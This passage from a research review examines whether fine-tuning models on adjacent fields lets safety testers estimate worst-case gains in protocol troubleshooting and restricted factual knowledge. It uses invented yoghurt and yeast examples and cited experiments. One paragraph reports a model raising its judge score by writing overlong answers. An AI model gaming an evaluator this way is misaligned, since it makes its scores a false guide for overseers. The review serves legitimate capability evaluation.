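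Safety testers also want to know how much of the gain from training on the real data can be reproduced by training on an adjacent field. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, came close to measuring this while looking for the best way to train a small open model. They had noticed that training on mathematics or programming often improved answers to science questions, and wanted to know whether it still helped when the training data also included science.

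Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of science problems, on two sets of programming problems, and on mixtures of science and programming problems. One programming set used the longest available answers and the other the shortest. They tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Training set | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
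| Science | 31,000 | 48.8% |
| Programming, longest answers | 31,000 | 47.3% |
| Programming, shortest answers | 31,000 | 36.7% |
| Science and programming, longest answers | 62,000 | 52.7% |
| Science and programming, shortest answers | 62,000 | 52.7% |

Training on programming data as a proxy for science data gave scores 1.5 points lower than training on science itself with the long answers, and 12.1 points lower with the short ones. The untrained model scored about 24%, so programming reproduced between half and nearly all of the gain from science. Random guessing would also score about 24%, so some of the gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Both programming sets came from the same field, and a tester without the science data could not have known which was the better proxy.

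When science data are mixed in, the difference between the two programming sets disappears. Guha and colleagues conclude that the gains from programming disappear, but both mixtures still scored 3.9 points higher than science data alone. That is only about eight questions on this test, and the mixtures contained twice as many examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the programming data added anything.

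The most likely explanation is that science and programming taught much the same habit of working at length and checking the result. In a separate experiment, Guha and colleagues removed the self-checking passages from 12,000 worked answers, which cut their average length from about 11,600 tokens to 300. The model trained on the shortened answers scored 31.5% on the science questions, compared with 45.6% for the model trained on the originals.

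Data from an adjacent field can substitute for target data to the extent that both teach the same way of reasoning. Someone who has the target data may gain little by adding the adjacent data. The score after training on adjacent data alone is also a poor guide to the score after training that includes target data. Programming datasets that produced scores 10.6 points apart on their own led to the same result once the science data was included.

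### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Both of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but some researchers think that reasoning transfers better with reinforcement learning (RL). Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model on a card game in which it had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%.

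The difference was much larger in a navigation task, where the model learned to give directions by compass point and then had to give them as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, and supervised training reduced it to 1.3%. A score that low suggests that the model kept giving compass directions. If so, it had carried over the old format rather than lost its ability to reason. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that when the card-game experiment was repeated, supervised models soon stopped following the changed instructions, and suggests that the cause was training with a single, fixed prompt. However, Chu and colleagues changed the rules within a task and did not test transfer between fields.

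Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did test it between fields. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics questions, using either a larger model's worked answers or rewards for correct final answers. Apart from science questions, where both copies improved by similar amounts, the results depended on the test:

| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
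|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Supervised training still allowed transfer, as the planning scores show, but it damaged other abilities that reinforcement learning did not. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than supervised training did. This makes sense because in reinforcement learning the model was learning from its own answers.

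The transferability index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100, so a very small gain in mathematics can inflate it. The index was 79.6 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 741.5 for a supervised copy trained on answers without long reasoning. The second figure is high because the copy improved very little in mathematics, and it doesn't mean that the copy transferred nine times as much.

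A fair comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised training also requires equal amounts of data. During reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to each question, while supervised training often uses just one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning, with eight answers per question, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training did worse with one answer per question. It did almost as well with as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, and equally well with the incorrect answers included. It did better than reinforcement learning when a tenth of the answers came from a stronger model.

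However, the other nine tenths came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the supervised model was partly copying the results of the reinforcement learning it was being compared with. Hou and colleagues also used a language model to label the solution methods in the training answers, and it found 138. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often to solve questions outside mathematics. This fits Goudarzi and colleagues' finding that methods carry over.

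The length of training also matters. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes models that first improved on unfamiliar reasoning tasks during supervised fine-tuning, then got worse. Reinforcement learning mostly restored what they had lost. Testing only the final version of a model may therefore miss the best one.

Safety testers often have a small set of expert answers, one per question. Hou and colleagues found that supervised training did worst under similar conditions, so a small gain from such a set is weak evidence that the skill cannot transfer. The failure of supervised training to improve gpt-oss at cybersecurity may be an example. More varied answers or reinforcement learning would provide a stronger test.

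If another model writes the answers, the tester also has to account for that model's knowledge. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a teacher model guides a small model's own attempts. Training on programming or science questions improved the small model's mathematics, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the field of the questions. A gain that appears to come from the adjacent field may therefore come from the teacher.

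### Tests between neighbouring sciences

Few experiments train a model on one natural science and test it on a neighbouring one. Most research on transfer between fields starts from mathematics, programming or logic puzzles.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, then tested it on all four. Mathematics improved by between 18 and 26 points whatever the training field, but logic hardly benefited from the other fields. Training on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie raised the model's score on such puzzles from 21% to 98%, while after training on anything else the score was at most 33%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that, of six fields, mathematics, programming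 and science benefited from training on other fields, while the other three needed training data of their own. Both papers connect these differences with how much of each field the model had seen in its original training.

The science scores of Yang and colleagues are weaker evidence of improved reasoning than they seem. Training on puzzles raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 10.7% to 29.2%, but guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model may have learned little more than to choose one of them. Training on science raised the score to 36.9%, but the training questions were multiple-choice, like the test questions.

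The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science scored 38.3%, one trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8%, and one trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4%. Testers who combine several proxy fields may therefore get different results depending on which field comes last.

Most studies that cover several natural sciences train on them together, so they cannot show how much training on one science helps a model in another it was not trained on. *Charting Empirical Laws for LLM Fine-Tuning in Scientific Multi-Discipline Learning* (2026) covers mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and geography, and reports that the fields helped one another inconsistently and that combining them could lower accuracy within a field. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) found consistent gains from joint training after converting data from different sciences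 to a common notation. The notation may explain the difference, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) comes closer to a real test. It describes training models on papers from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, then testing them on biology papers. Accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points for a smaller model and 5.6 for a larger one. But the test had only 160 pairs of papers, so these gains amount to five and nine more correct predictions, which could easily be chance.

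*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer within a single science depended on the type of task. Models trained to predict one numerical property of materials often became better at predicting another. GPT-4.1's typical error on the second property fell from 16 to 7.9. But training on numerical properties did not help models classify crystals, and training on classification rarely helped them predict numerical properties. This resembles the result in mathematics, although some of the numerical gain may come from learning what range of values to expect.

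The rotating design of Goudarzi and colleagues would also work for harmless laboratory subjects. A researcher could pair each of two subjects, yeast and milk bacteria, with each of two ways of finding a fault, such as retracing the steps and comparing batches. The researcher could also measure the proxy gap by adding a run trained on other problems from the target group.

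## Do protocol reasoning and troubleshooting improve with training on other procedures?

Models trained on everyday procedures get better at writing procedures, even on subjects outside their training. There is much less evidence that this training helps them work out why a procedure failed. Troubleshooting depends more on experience in a particular field.

### What the two skills demand

Besides following the order of the steps and the conditions that each one creates, as in the yeast example, a model has to notice faults in the protocol itself. Some faults are much harder to notice than others, as the damaged protocols in *LabCompiler* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty laboratory instructions, show. Some of these protocols prepare one number of samples and later use reagents for another, which anyone who counts carefully can notice. Others omit a step that a later step relies on. This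 is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reader has to work out what each step requires and check that an earlier step provided it. Another protocol has an incubation temperature changed from 37 °C to 4 °C. Laboratories commonly use both temperatures, so the reader has to know which one this step needs.

Troubleshooting runs the other way, from an unexpected result to its cause. In terms of probability,

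P(cause | result) ∝ P(cause) × P(result | cause),

so a suspect is more likely if it is a common fault and if it usually produces the result in question. Weighing suspects in this way is a general skill. Knowing how common each fault is and what it looks like takes experience in the field.

Suppose a batch of yoghurt comes out grainy, and the only possible causes are an old culture and leaving the jars warm for too long. In this invented example, old cultures are twice as common as overlong warming, but 80% of batches left warm too long turn grainy, compared with 10% of those made with an old culture. The odds of an old culture against overlong warming are 2 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.8, or 1 to 4, so the jars probably stayed warm too long. A model that doesn't know what graininess indicates would reason correctly but give the wrong answer, putting the odds at 2 to 1 for the old culture.

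Few recipe books print such figures, though people who make yoghurt every week know them roughly. A model that knew the figures but ignored the graininess would give the same wrong answer as one that didn't know them, so the answer alone can't show whether the model lacked a fact or a skill.

### Training on everyday procedures

The best evidence on writing procedures comes from *How2Everything*. The paper extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages on 14 topics, including cooking, law and transport, and set aside 7,000 as a test. The model receives a goal, a list of materials and the required number of steps, and must write the steps. A second model, the judge, compares them with the original and looks for a critical failure, which is an error serious enough to stop the reader from achieving the goal or make the instructions unusable. For example, one model explained how to sell a share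 in a jointly owned flat but left out the 30 days co-owners have to decide whether to buy it. The score is the percentage of procedures without a critical failure.

The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 examples. Individual annotators agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, so the judge is somewhat less reliable than a person. The annotators agreed much less on which step failed first (Krippendorff's α of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on whether the procedure failed at all (0.59). The researchers therefore used only the overall verdict. This is sensible for scoring, but it means the training never rewarded a model for locating a fault, which is most of troubleshooting.

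Reinforcement learning on 100,000 of the remaining procedures raised the scores of three small models by 13.2, 10.1 and 10.6 points. A model trained against a judge may learn to get higher scores without giving better answers. In a preliminary run, Qwen3-8B reached 67.0% by writing answers about 50% longer than the originals. After the researchers added a reward for keeping to the original length, training raised its score from 38.5% to 48.6%. The three models still gained between 6.8 and 11.1 points when GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge.

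Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models by 1.2 to 8.2 points, probably because it taught them to copy one version of each procedure when many would have worked. This is another reason not to conclude much from a small gain after supervised training with one answer per question.

### How far the gain crosses topics

The researchers also trained copies of Qwen3-8B on a single topic and tested them on all 14. This resembles the situation of a tester who has only proxy data.

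| Training topic | Score on all topics | Score on science | Score on food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 45.1% | 42.2% |
| All 14 | 48.6% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Science, mathematics and technology | 47.9% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Food and dining | 44.1% | 47.0% | 50.3% |

The copy that trained only on science gained 8.4 points on science and an average of 9.5 on the other 13 topics. The copy that trained only on food gained 8.1 points on food and an average of 5.3 elsewhere.

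The table also gives a rough measure of the proxy gap. On science procedures, the model scored 6.5 points lower when trained on food than when trained on science, and only 1.9 points higher than with no training. On food procedures, the gap from training on science instead was 0.6 points. The difference between the two gaps could be partly chance, because each has a standard error of up to about 3 points, with 500 test procedures per topic, and there was only one training run per topic. On the full test of 7,000 procedures, however, science was clearly the better training set.

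The science topic may be more varied, since its procedures range from numerical calculations to standard laboratory work. Similarity between topics probably matters too. Training on food raised the home and hobbies score by 7.8 points, more than training on science did, but raised the travel score by only 2.7 points.

The science result alone does not prove that the model learned a general skill, because a gain from learning the format would also carry over to other topics. *How2Everything* also tested the same training on versions of Olmo 3 7B from different points in its original training, which is more informative. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a version 10% of the way through and 20.3 points to the finished one. That difference is too large for the gain to come mostly from learning the format.

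That doesn't show what the finished model gained. It had also learned more facts by then. Because the judge counts a missing time or temperature as a critical failure, some of the improvement may also come from stating quantities that the model already knew but used to leave out.

Memorising web pages explains less of the improvement. The researchers included the source pages up to ten times in a late stage of a model's training. The 7B model could then predict the pages' wording almost perfectly, but its score on procedures from them rose only from 14.0% to 16.5%. A 32B model gained more, up to 6.1 points.

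The gains were also mostly limited to the task the models were trained on. Across 12 other tests, the three models improved by at most about one point on average, and their scores on graduate-level science questions changed by less than a point.

Longer procedures remained difficult. Across seven models, each extra step cut the odds of writing a procedure without a critical failure by about a fifth. At that rate, a model with a 50% chance of success on a five-step procedure would have about a 25% chance on a ten-step one. Nobody carried out the procedures, so a passing score means only that the text looked right to the judge.

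### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The closest study of laboratory troubleshooting after fine-tuning is by Wallace and colleagues, published in August 2025. They trained gpt-oss specifically to improve its weak protocol debugging, but it stayed far below human experts. The tuned model did better on questions that mostly call for knowledge. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a multiple-choice set that included tacit knowledge (practical knowledge that people seldom write down), but lower than o3 on all the other internal biology tests.

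Wallace and colleagues compared the model with a fairly high human standard. On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which consists of published protocols with deliberate errors, the standard was an expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 54%. On their own troubleshooting test, they compared the model with people on only 52 questions, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

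Part of the tuned model's overall gain came from no longer refusing to answer. This mattered most on one set of long written questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the tuned model scored higher than the experts. There were few refusals on the other internal biology tests, so refusals can't explain the model's weakness at debugging.

Some of the training data also came from the target field itself, so the study can't show how much of any gain a neighbouring field would have produced. The model's shortfall against the experts is more informative. If data this close to the target did not bring the model up to their level, more distant data probably would not have either, at least with the same model and a similar amount of training.

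All of this concerns a model from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of an open-weight model released in 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, but it measured how many sensitive biology questions the model's safeguards blocked, not what the model could do after further training. Meta's model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, but that rating doesn't show how well a fine-tuned version would troubleshoot.

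Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives troubleshooting results for an open-weight model, which did no better than similar open models on ProtocolQA but roughly matched human experts on a virology troubleshooting test. Experts average only 22% on the full version of that test, so matching them is a modest result.

Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests can give only a lower bound on the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously when outsiders can modify a model.

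### Missing skill or missing unwritten facts?

gpt-oss may have done badly at debugging because it could not reason from a result to its cause, or because it lacked facts that experts pick up at the bench. The results on ProtocolQA favour missing skill. Its protocols come from published sources, so much of what a solver needs should be in print, and the model had a web browser. (The researchers blocked some sites to stop it from looking up the originals.) The model's good score on the tacit-knowledge questions also suggests that it had picked up a fair number of unwritten facts, although it only had to recognise them in a list of options.

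Wallace and colleagues' own troubleshooting test is better suited to revealing missing facts. Its questions come from unpublished protocols and concern physical handling, such as how to break up a tissue sample. The tuned model and the original gpt-oss both did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models, so fine-tuning does not explain the tuned model's lead.

Newer models have similar trouble. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks drawn from changes scientists made to published protocols in real work. Nine models were tested with the protocol and internet access. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others, including the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and no human experts took the test for comparison.

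The models were relatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion. They were worse at tasks that called for tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider most likely, which Sivakumar and colleagues suggest may explain the models' troubleshooting results. In the yoghurt example, this would mean weighing the suspects correctly but with the wrong figures. Sivakumar and colleagues based this suggestion on an informal reading of the failures and did not test it.

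Their repeated trials suggest another cause. When they counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5 recovered 39.5% of the marks it had been missing, and the three GPT-5.6 models about a fifth. A model that finds the right answer in one attempt out of ten probably has the facts it needs, or can find them online, but fails to use them consistently. Some of these successes will have been lucky guesses, so the figures are only a rough guide.

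*Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that an agent's errors in protocol troubleshooting were errors of diagnosis. These errors could reflect a lack of skill or incorrect knowledge, because a model that reasoned perfectly from the wrong figures would also misdiagnose the problem. Newer tests are more realistic but don't settle which is lacking. *LABBench2* (2026), for example, uses longer protocols and sometimes requires the model to find the error in the published document itself.

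An open-book test could separate the two explanations if it supplied the unwritten facts as well as the published ones. The experts who wrote a protocol would list what commonly goes wrong at every step, how often, and what each fault looks like, since a list covering only the faulty step would give away the answer. If a model with the list reached the experts' level, it had been missing facts. If its score hardly changed, it was probably missing the skill, though the list might also have left something out. Researchers could test the list by giving it to scientists from another field, who know how to troubleshoot but lack the local experience. If those scientists did well, the list was good enough.

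Testing models on invented machines would also help. Researchers could write down every rule, including how often each part fails, so that no facts were left unwritten. If a model had already practised the answer format and still blamed the wrong part, it would have to be reasoning badly. Researchers could then train it on fault records from other invented machines and see whether it improved. If it did, and models fail at real protocols for the same reason, harmless training data could close much of the gap with experts, and a low score before that training would be weak support for an inability argument. If models fail at real protocols because they lack unwritten facts, that training would help much less, but a user with laboratory experience might supply the facts in the prompt.

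## Does training on one field teach facts about its neighbour?

Training on one field can teach a model a fact about a neighbouring field only if the training data include that fact or enough information to infer it. Even then, the model may not learn it.

### Why some facts cannot cross

Suppose a model has learned the birthday of everyone in a village except the baker. The other birthdays reveal nothing about the baker's, so the model can only guess and will be right about once in 365 tries. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example of arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. They prove that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy will sometimes state false birthdays for people missing from its training text, whatever its design. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids the error but still can't give the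 date.

The same reasoning covers fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model is the product of the base model, the new data and some random numbers (which set the order of the examples, for instance). A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, therefore limits what it can contain:

I(F; fine-tuned model) ≤ I(F; base model) + I(F; new data | base model),

where F is the fact and I measures information about it in bits. The last term is what the new data would reveal about F to someone who already knew everything in the base model. If that term is zero, no training method can add anything. In reinforcement learning the grader's scores count as data too, so a grader who knows the answer can give it away.

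### Independent, inferable and shared facts

Whether the last term is zero depends on the fact. A target fact is independent of the adjacent field if the adjacent data contain no information about it. Suppose again that testers train a model on yoghurt records and then ask it about yeast. The 26 °C limit of the invented strain Marlow 7 is independent if it appears only in the supplier's leaflet.

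A fact is inferable if the adjacent data don't state it but someone could work it out from them, perhaps using general knowledge. The 26 °C limit would become inferable, to within a degree, if one yoghurt maker shared a warm cupboard with a baker and noted that the baker's Marlow 7 dough rose at 25 °C but stayed flat at 27 °C.

A shared fact is one that both fields use and that appears in the adjacent field's data. For example, yoghurt records may well include the fact that a large covered pan of boiled liquid takes hours to cool to 30 °C, which is also true of sugar water for yeast.

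How a question is classed can depend on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose a model knows only that yeasts tend to stop growing somewhere between 25 and 45 °C. It has about a 5% chance of guessing Marlow 7's temperature limit to the degree, but about a 25% chance of coming within two degrees, which may be close enough to save the culture.

Independent facts can be public. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example of notes from public meetings, which may contain unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else.

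Experiments confirm that training a model on some facts hardly helps it with similar but independent ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is, and tested it on other questions of the same kinds. The training data was therefore about as close to the test questions as it could be. They counted a fact as unknown if, before fine-tuning, the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts with varied prompts. With each of five training sets, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, even after 50 passes through the data. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since many places are in the same few countries.

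### Facts that the data do contain

Facts shared by two fields can transfer between them in principle, but models learn some facts much better than others. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on two very different kinds of material. In one experiment, they rewrote everyday chatbot conversations in ten tones, such as sarcastic and melancholic, and trained a separate copy of the model on 500 to 700 conversations in each tone. Another model then matched ten replies to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy.

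In the other experiment, the model was trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports news from 2024, which was more recent than its original training data. It then answered only 11% of questions about facts in the articles correctly, such as the heat index in a Philippine town on a particular day.

These experiments differ in several ways at once. Every training conversation used the tone, but a given temperature may have appeared in only one sentence. Picking one of ten tones takes only three or four bits, while the articles contained hundreds of facts. The tone test also resembled the training data, whereas in the news test a model trained only on articles had to answer questions.

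Zhao and colleagues therefore separately varied the amount, type and format of the information, and the kind of test. They fine-tuned almost 700 models and ran six tests on each, for a total of nearly 4,000 runs. They allowed about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in every format. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly all five times when the facts were in the prompt.

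Models found numerical facts harder to learn than categorical ones, such as which fossils occur together, especially when they were trained on articles. Their wrong numbers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude but often not close. For example, one model gave 912 donors instead of 578. Training on questions and answers worked better than training on articles for almost every test, including filling in gaps in articles. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text rose in proportion.

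The models were poor at multi-step reasoning that relied on facts they had learned, even when they could state those facts on request and their training included examples of such reasoning. Some of the questions didn't obviously call for the relevant fact. One asked how many members of parliament a diplomat might realistically meet in four years, and the relevant fact was that a particular diplomat had met 107. The low scores may therefore show mainly that the models failed to recall the fact at the right moment. Troubleshooting also requires this kind of recall.

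Training on a textbook from the adjacent field is thus a poor way to teach a model even the facts in that textbook, so a gain in troubleshooting after such training is less likely to come from shared facts. But training on manuals from the target field would teach their facts poorly too. If testers measured a proxy gap by training on such manuals, the gap could be small because the model had failed to learn the restricted facts, even if those facts were important.

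All of this applies to fairly small training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues expect different trends with much more data. Their models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at using new facts in reasoning.

### Are style and fact different in kind?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the usual contrast between customising a model for a task and giving it knowledge is "a distinction without a difference". If they are right, the contrast between skill transfer and knowledge transfer is also doubtful.

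One argument is that teaching a task means giving the model information about the task, and teaching a fact means changing how the model responds when the fact comes up, so training can move from one to the other in small steps. A developer could train a model to write British English, then to write as a British person, then as a footballer who plays for England, then as a footballer whose team has just won the World Cup. By the end the model has learned to say that England won, and it is hard to say at which step it went from learning a style to learning a fact.

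The experiments found no significant difference between teaching facts about a character the model had to play and teaching facts about the real world when the other factors were held constant. This supports the view that a style is easier to teach because it involves little information and no numbers, and is tested in a way that resembles the training.

The objection is especially hard to answer for troubleshooting. An experienced yoghurt maker who sees a grainy batch and suspects overlong warming seems to have a skill, but the same expertise written down as a table of faults and their usual signs looks like a list of facts. If knowledge and skill don't differ in kind, testers can't predict what will transfer by deciding which one this expertise is.

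However, Zhao and colleagues tested only how well a model learns information that is in its training data. The logical argument is about what the data leave out, and it applies to styles as well. For example, training a model on sarcastic replies will not teach it the house style of a newspaper it has never seen.

So the objection changes how the distinction should be drawn more than it undermines it. Testers should ask whether the adjacent data contain the information the target task needs, whatever they call it. A habit such as comparing two batches can transfer because it appears in the records of both fields, often many times. The 26 °C limit doesn't appear in the yoghurt records at all. The table of faults falls in between, because some faults have the same signs in both fields and others don't. Testers have to sort the table entry by entry, and calling all of it a skill would hide this.

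The amount of information also matters, and differences in it can be enormous. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that could adapt a model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from below 30% to 72.2%. The study covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not learning new facts.

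In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a model's accuracy on similar problems from 76% to 91% by adjusting just 13 numbers (26 bytes). Part of the gain was probably due to format, because the same model scored 88.2% without training in another set-up. But in that set-up, training 13 numbers also raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%.

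Twenty-six bytes can't store even seven random nine-digit catalogue numbers, so an improvement that fits in them must come almost entirely from better use of what the model already contains. New independent facts can't be compressed this way, because each one needs its own space and must appear in the training data.

Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. They suggest this is because supervised training makes the model absorb everything in a worked answer, relevant or not. A tester who uses it therefore has more reason to check whether the model has learned new facts.

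There is also some evidence that models learn tasks and facts in different places. A language model has attention layers, which carry information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and seem to store many of its facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a mixture of familiar and new facts and changed only some of the layers:

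| Layers trained | Familiar facts in training set | New facts in training set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Attention only | 94.6% | 1.0% |

The model already knew the familiar facts, so its score on them shows whether it learned to answer in the required form. When only the attention layers were trained, it learned the form but almost none of the new facts.

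This result counts against the claim that there is no difference at all, but not decisively. The task only required short answers to short questions, which takes very little information, so the result also fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the amount of information is what matters. Still, the result suggests training only the attention layers on adjacent data as a check. If this produces the same gain as training the whole model, new facts probably did not cause the gain. Nobody seems to have tried this with protocols.

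### New facts can damage old ones

Adjacent data can also make a model worse at facts about the target field. Gekhman and colleagues made the best-known early study of this, using Google's PaLM 2-S. The model learned new facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned few of the new facts, and then declined as it learned the rest. The relationship was close to linear:

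accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the shares of the training set made up of familiar facts and new facts that the model had learned by then. When half the training facts were new, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% once the model had learned everything. With only new facts, accuracy on questions that the model had reliably answered before fell to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their facts in their original training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. They suggested that learning unfamiliar facts teaches a model to give answers that aren't based on facts it already has. They tested only one model, but later studies, reviewed in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), also found more false statements in long-form answers.

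Kaplan and colleagues later reproduced the effect in Qwen and Llama models, which lost about 15 points on familiar facts, but they challenged the explanation. They taught a model invented facts about places. The model began to make mistakes about real cities when the places had plausible names such as Bergadena, but it forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. A general habit of bluffing should have appeared in both cases, so the more likely cause is that new facts interfere with similar stored facts.

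The damage is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from an earlier version's answers. This cut the damage to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The slow learning in the earlier study therefore does not mean that models cannot learn new facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies to test how far the damage from training on new facts spreads. They trained a model on four kinds of fact about people, such as their university and year of birth, and made all the facts of one kind new to the model. Accuracy fell by more than half on familiar facts of that kind, and by less on the other kinds and on real facts from Wikidata, a public database. A small number of new facts did more harm when the training set contained no familiar facts of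 the same kind. Adding some familiar material late in training repaired much of the damage.

Dang and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to similar wording, while Kaplan and colleagues stress similar names. Neighbouring fields often share both. A model that learns the preferred temperatures of a hundred unfamiliar yoghurt cultures may start to give wrong temperatures for yeasts it used to answer correctly. The target score would then understate what the model could do, so the fact quiz is useful even when nobody expects the training to add facts. A fall in the quiz score is a reason to test an earlier version of the model.

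### Facts that follow from other facts

Facts that a model can infer from its training data are the strongest exception to the claim that restricted facts do not transfer from one field to the other. Even after every sentence that states a fact is removed, the remaining text may contain enough hints to reconstruct it, and the model can do this during training without writing out any reasoning.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five well-known cities code names, such as City 50337, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from other cities at least 2,000 km away. None of the training examples included the five cities' real names. Afterwards, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about which country it was in and what people ate there. In other experiments, models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could identify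 whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write its definition.

How much this matters for proxy data depends partly on how many hints a model needs. The researchers used about 5,000 examples for each city, all directly relevant to the answer. A passing remark about a baker's dough in a large set of yoghurt records is much weaker evidence. The model also already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect it with a new name. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old, so these results are a poor guide to the limits of current models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* lists further cases, including models that could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples of it.

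Outside language, biological sequence models have regained filtered content after training on related data, according to Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

That result carries over to facts stated in language only where those facts follow a similar pattern, as the boiling points of some alcohols do. Ethanol boils at about 78 °C, and the next two alcohols in the series, each one carbon atom longer than the last, boil at about 97 and 118 °C. Continuing the sequence gives about 138 °C for the next one, which is correct. But the same method fails for melting points, which fall from −98 °C for methanol to −114 °C and −126 °C, then jump to −90 °C. Suppliers' catalogue numbers for these alcohols follow no chemical pattern.

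Related items in a sequence model's training data have a lot in common, so the model can probably infer missing content from them, as it could with boiling points but not catalogue numbers. Wei and colleagues also describe these models' predictive ability as modest, and note that filtering has shown some promise in language models. This fits the results for language models trained without certain facts. But not all restricted facts written in words are arbitrary. A working temperature or a quantity may follow closely from published values for similar materials.

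Testers can look for target-field facts that can be inferred from the adjacent data by giving that data to specialists who don't know the target field and asking them to answer the fact quiz. Any question they can answer from the data is not independent of it. A question they can't answer may still not be independent, because a model may pick up a pattern spread over thousands of examples that a reader would miss. If a question is independent and the fine-tuned model still answers it correctly more often than chance, the fact must already have been in the base model.

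## Can adjacent data bring out facts the model already holds?

Training on adjacent data can bring out a restricted fact that the model already holds in latent form. The inequality in the previous section allows for this because it includes both what the base model already contains and what the new data add.

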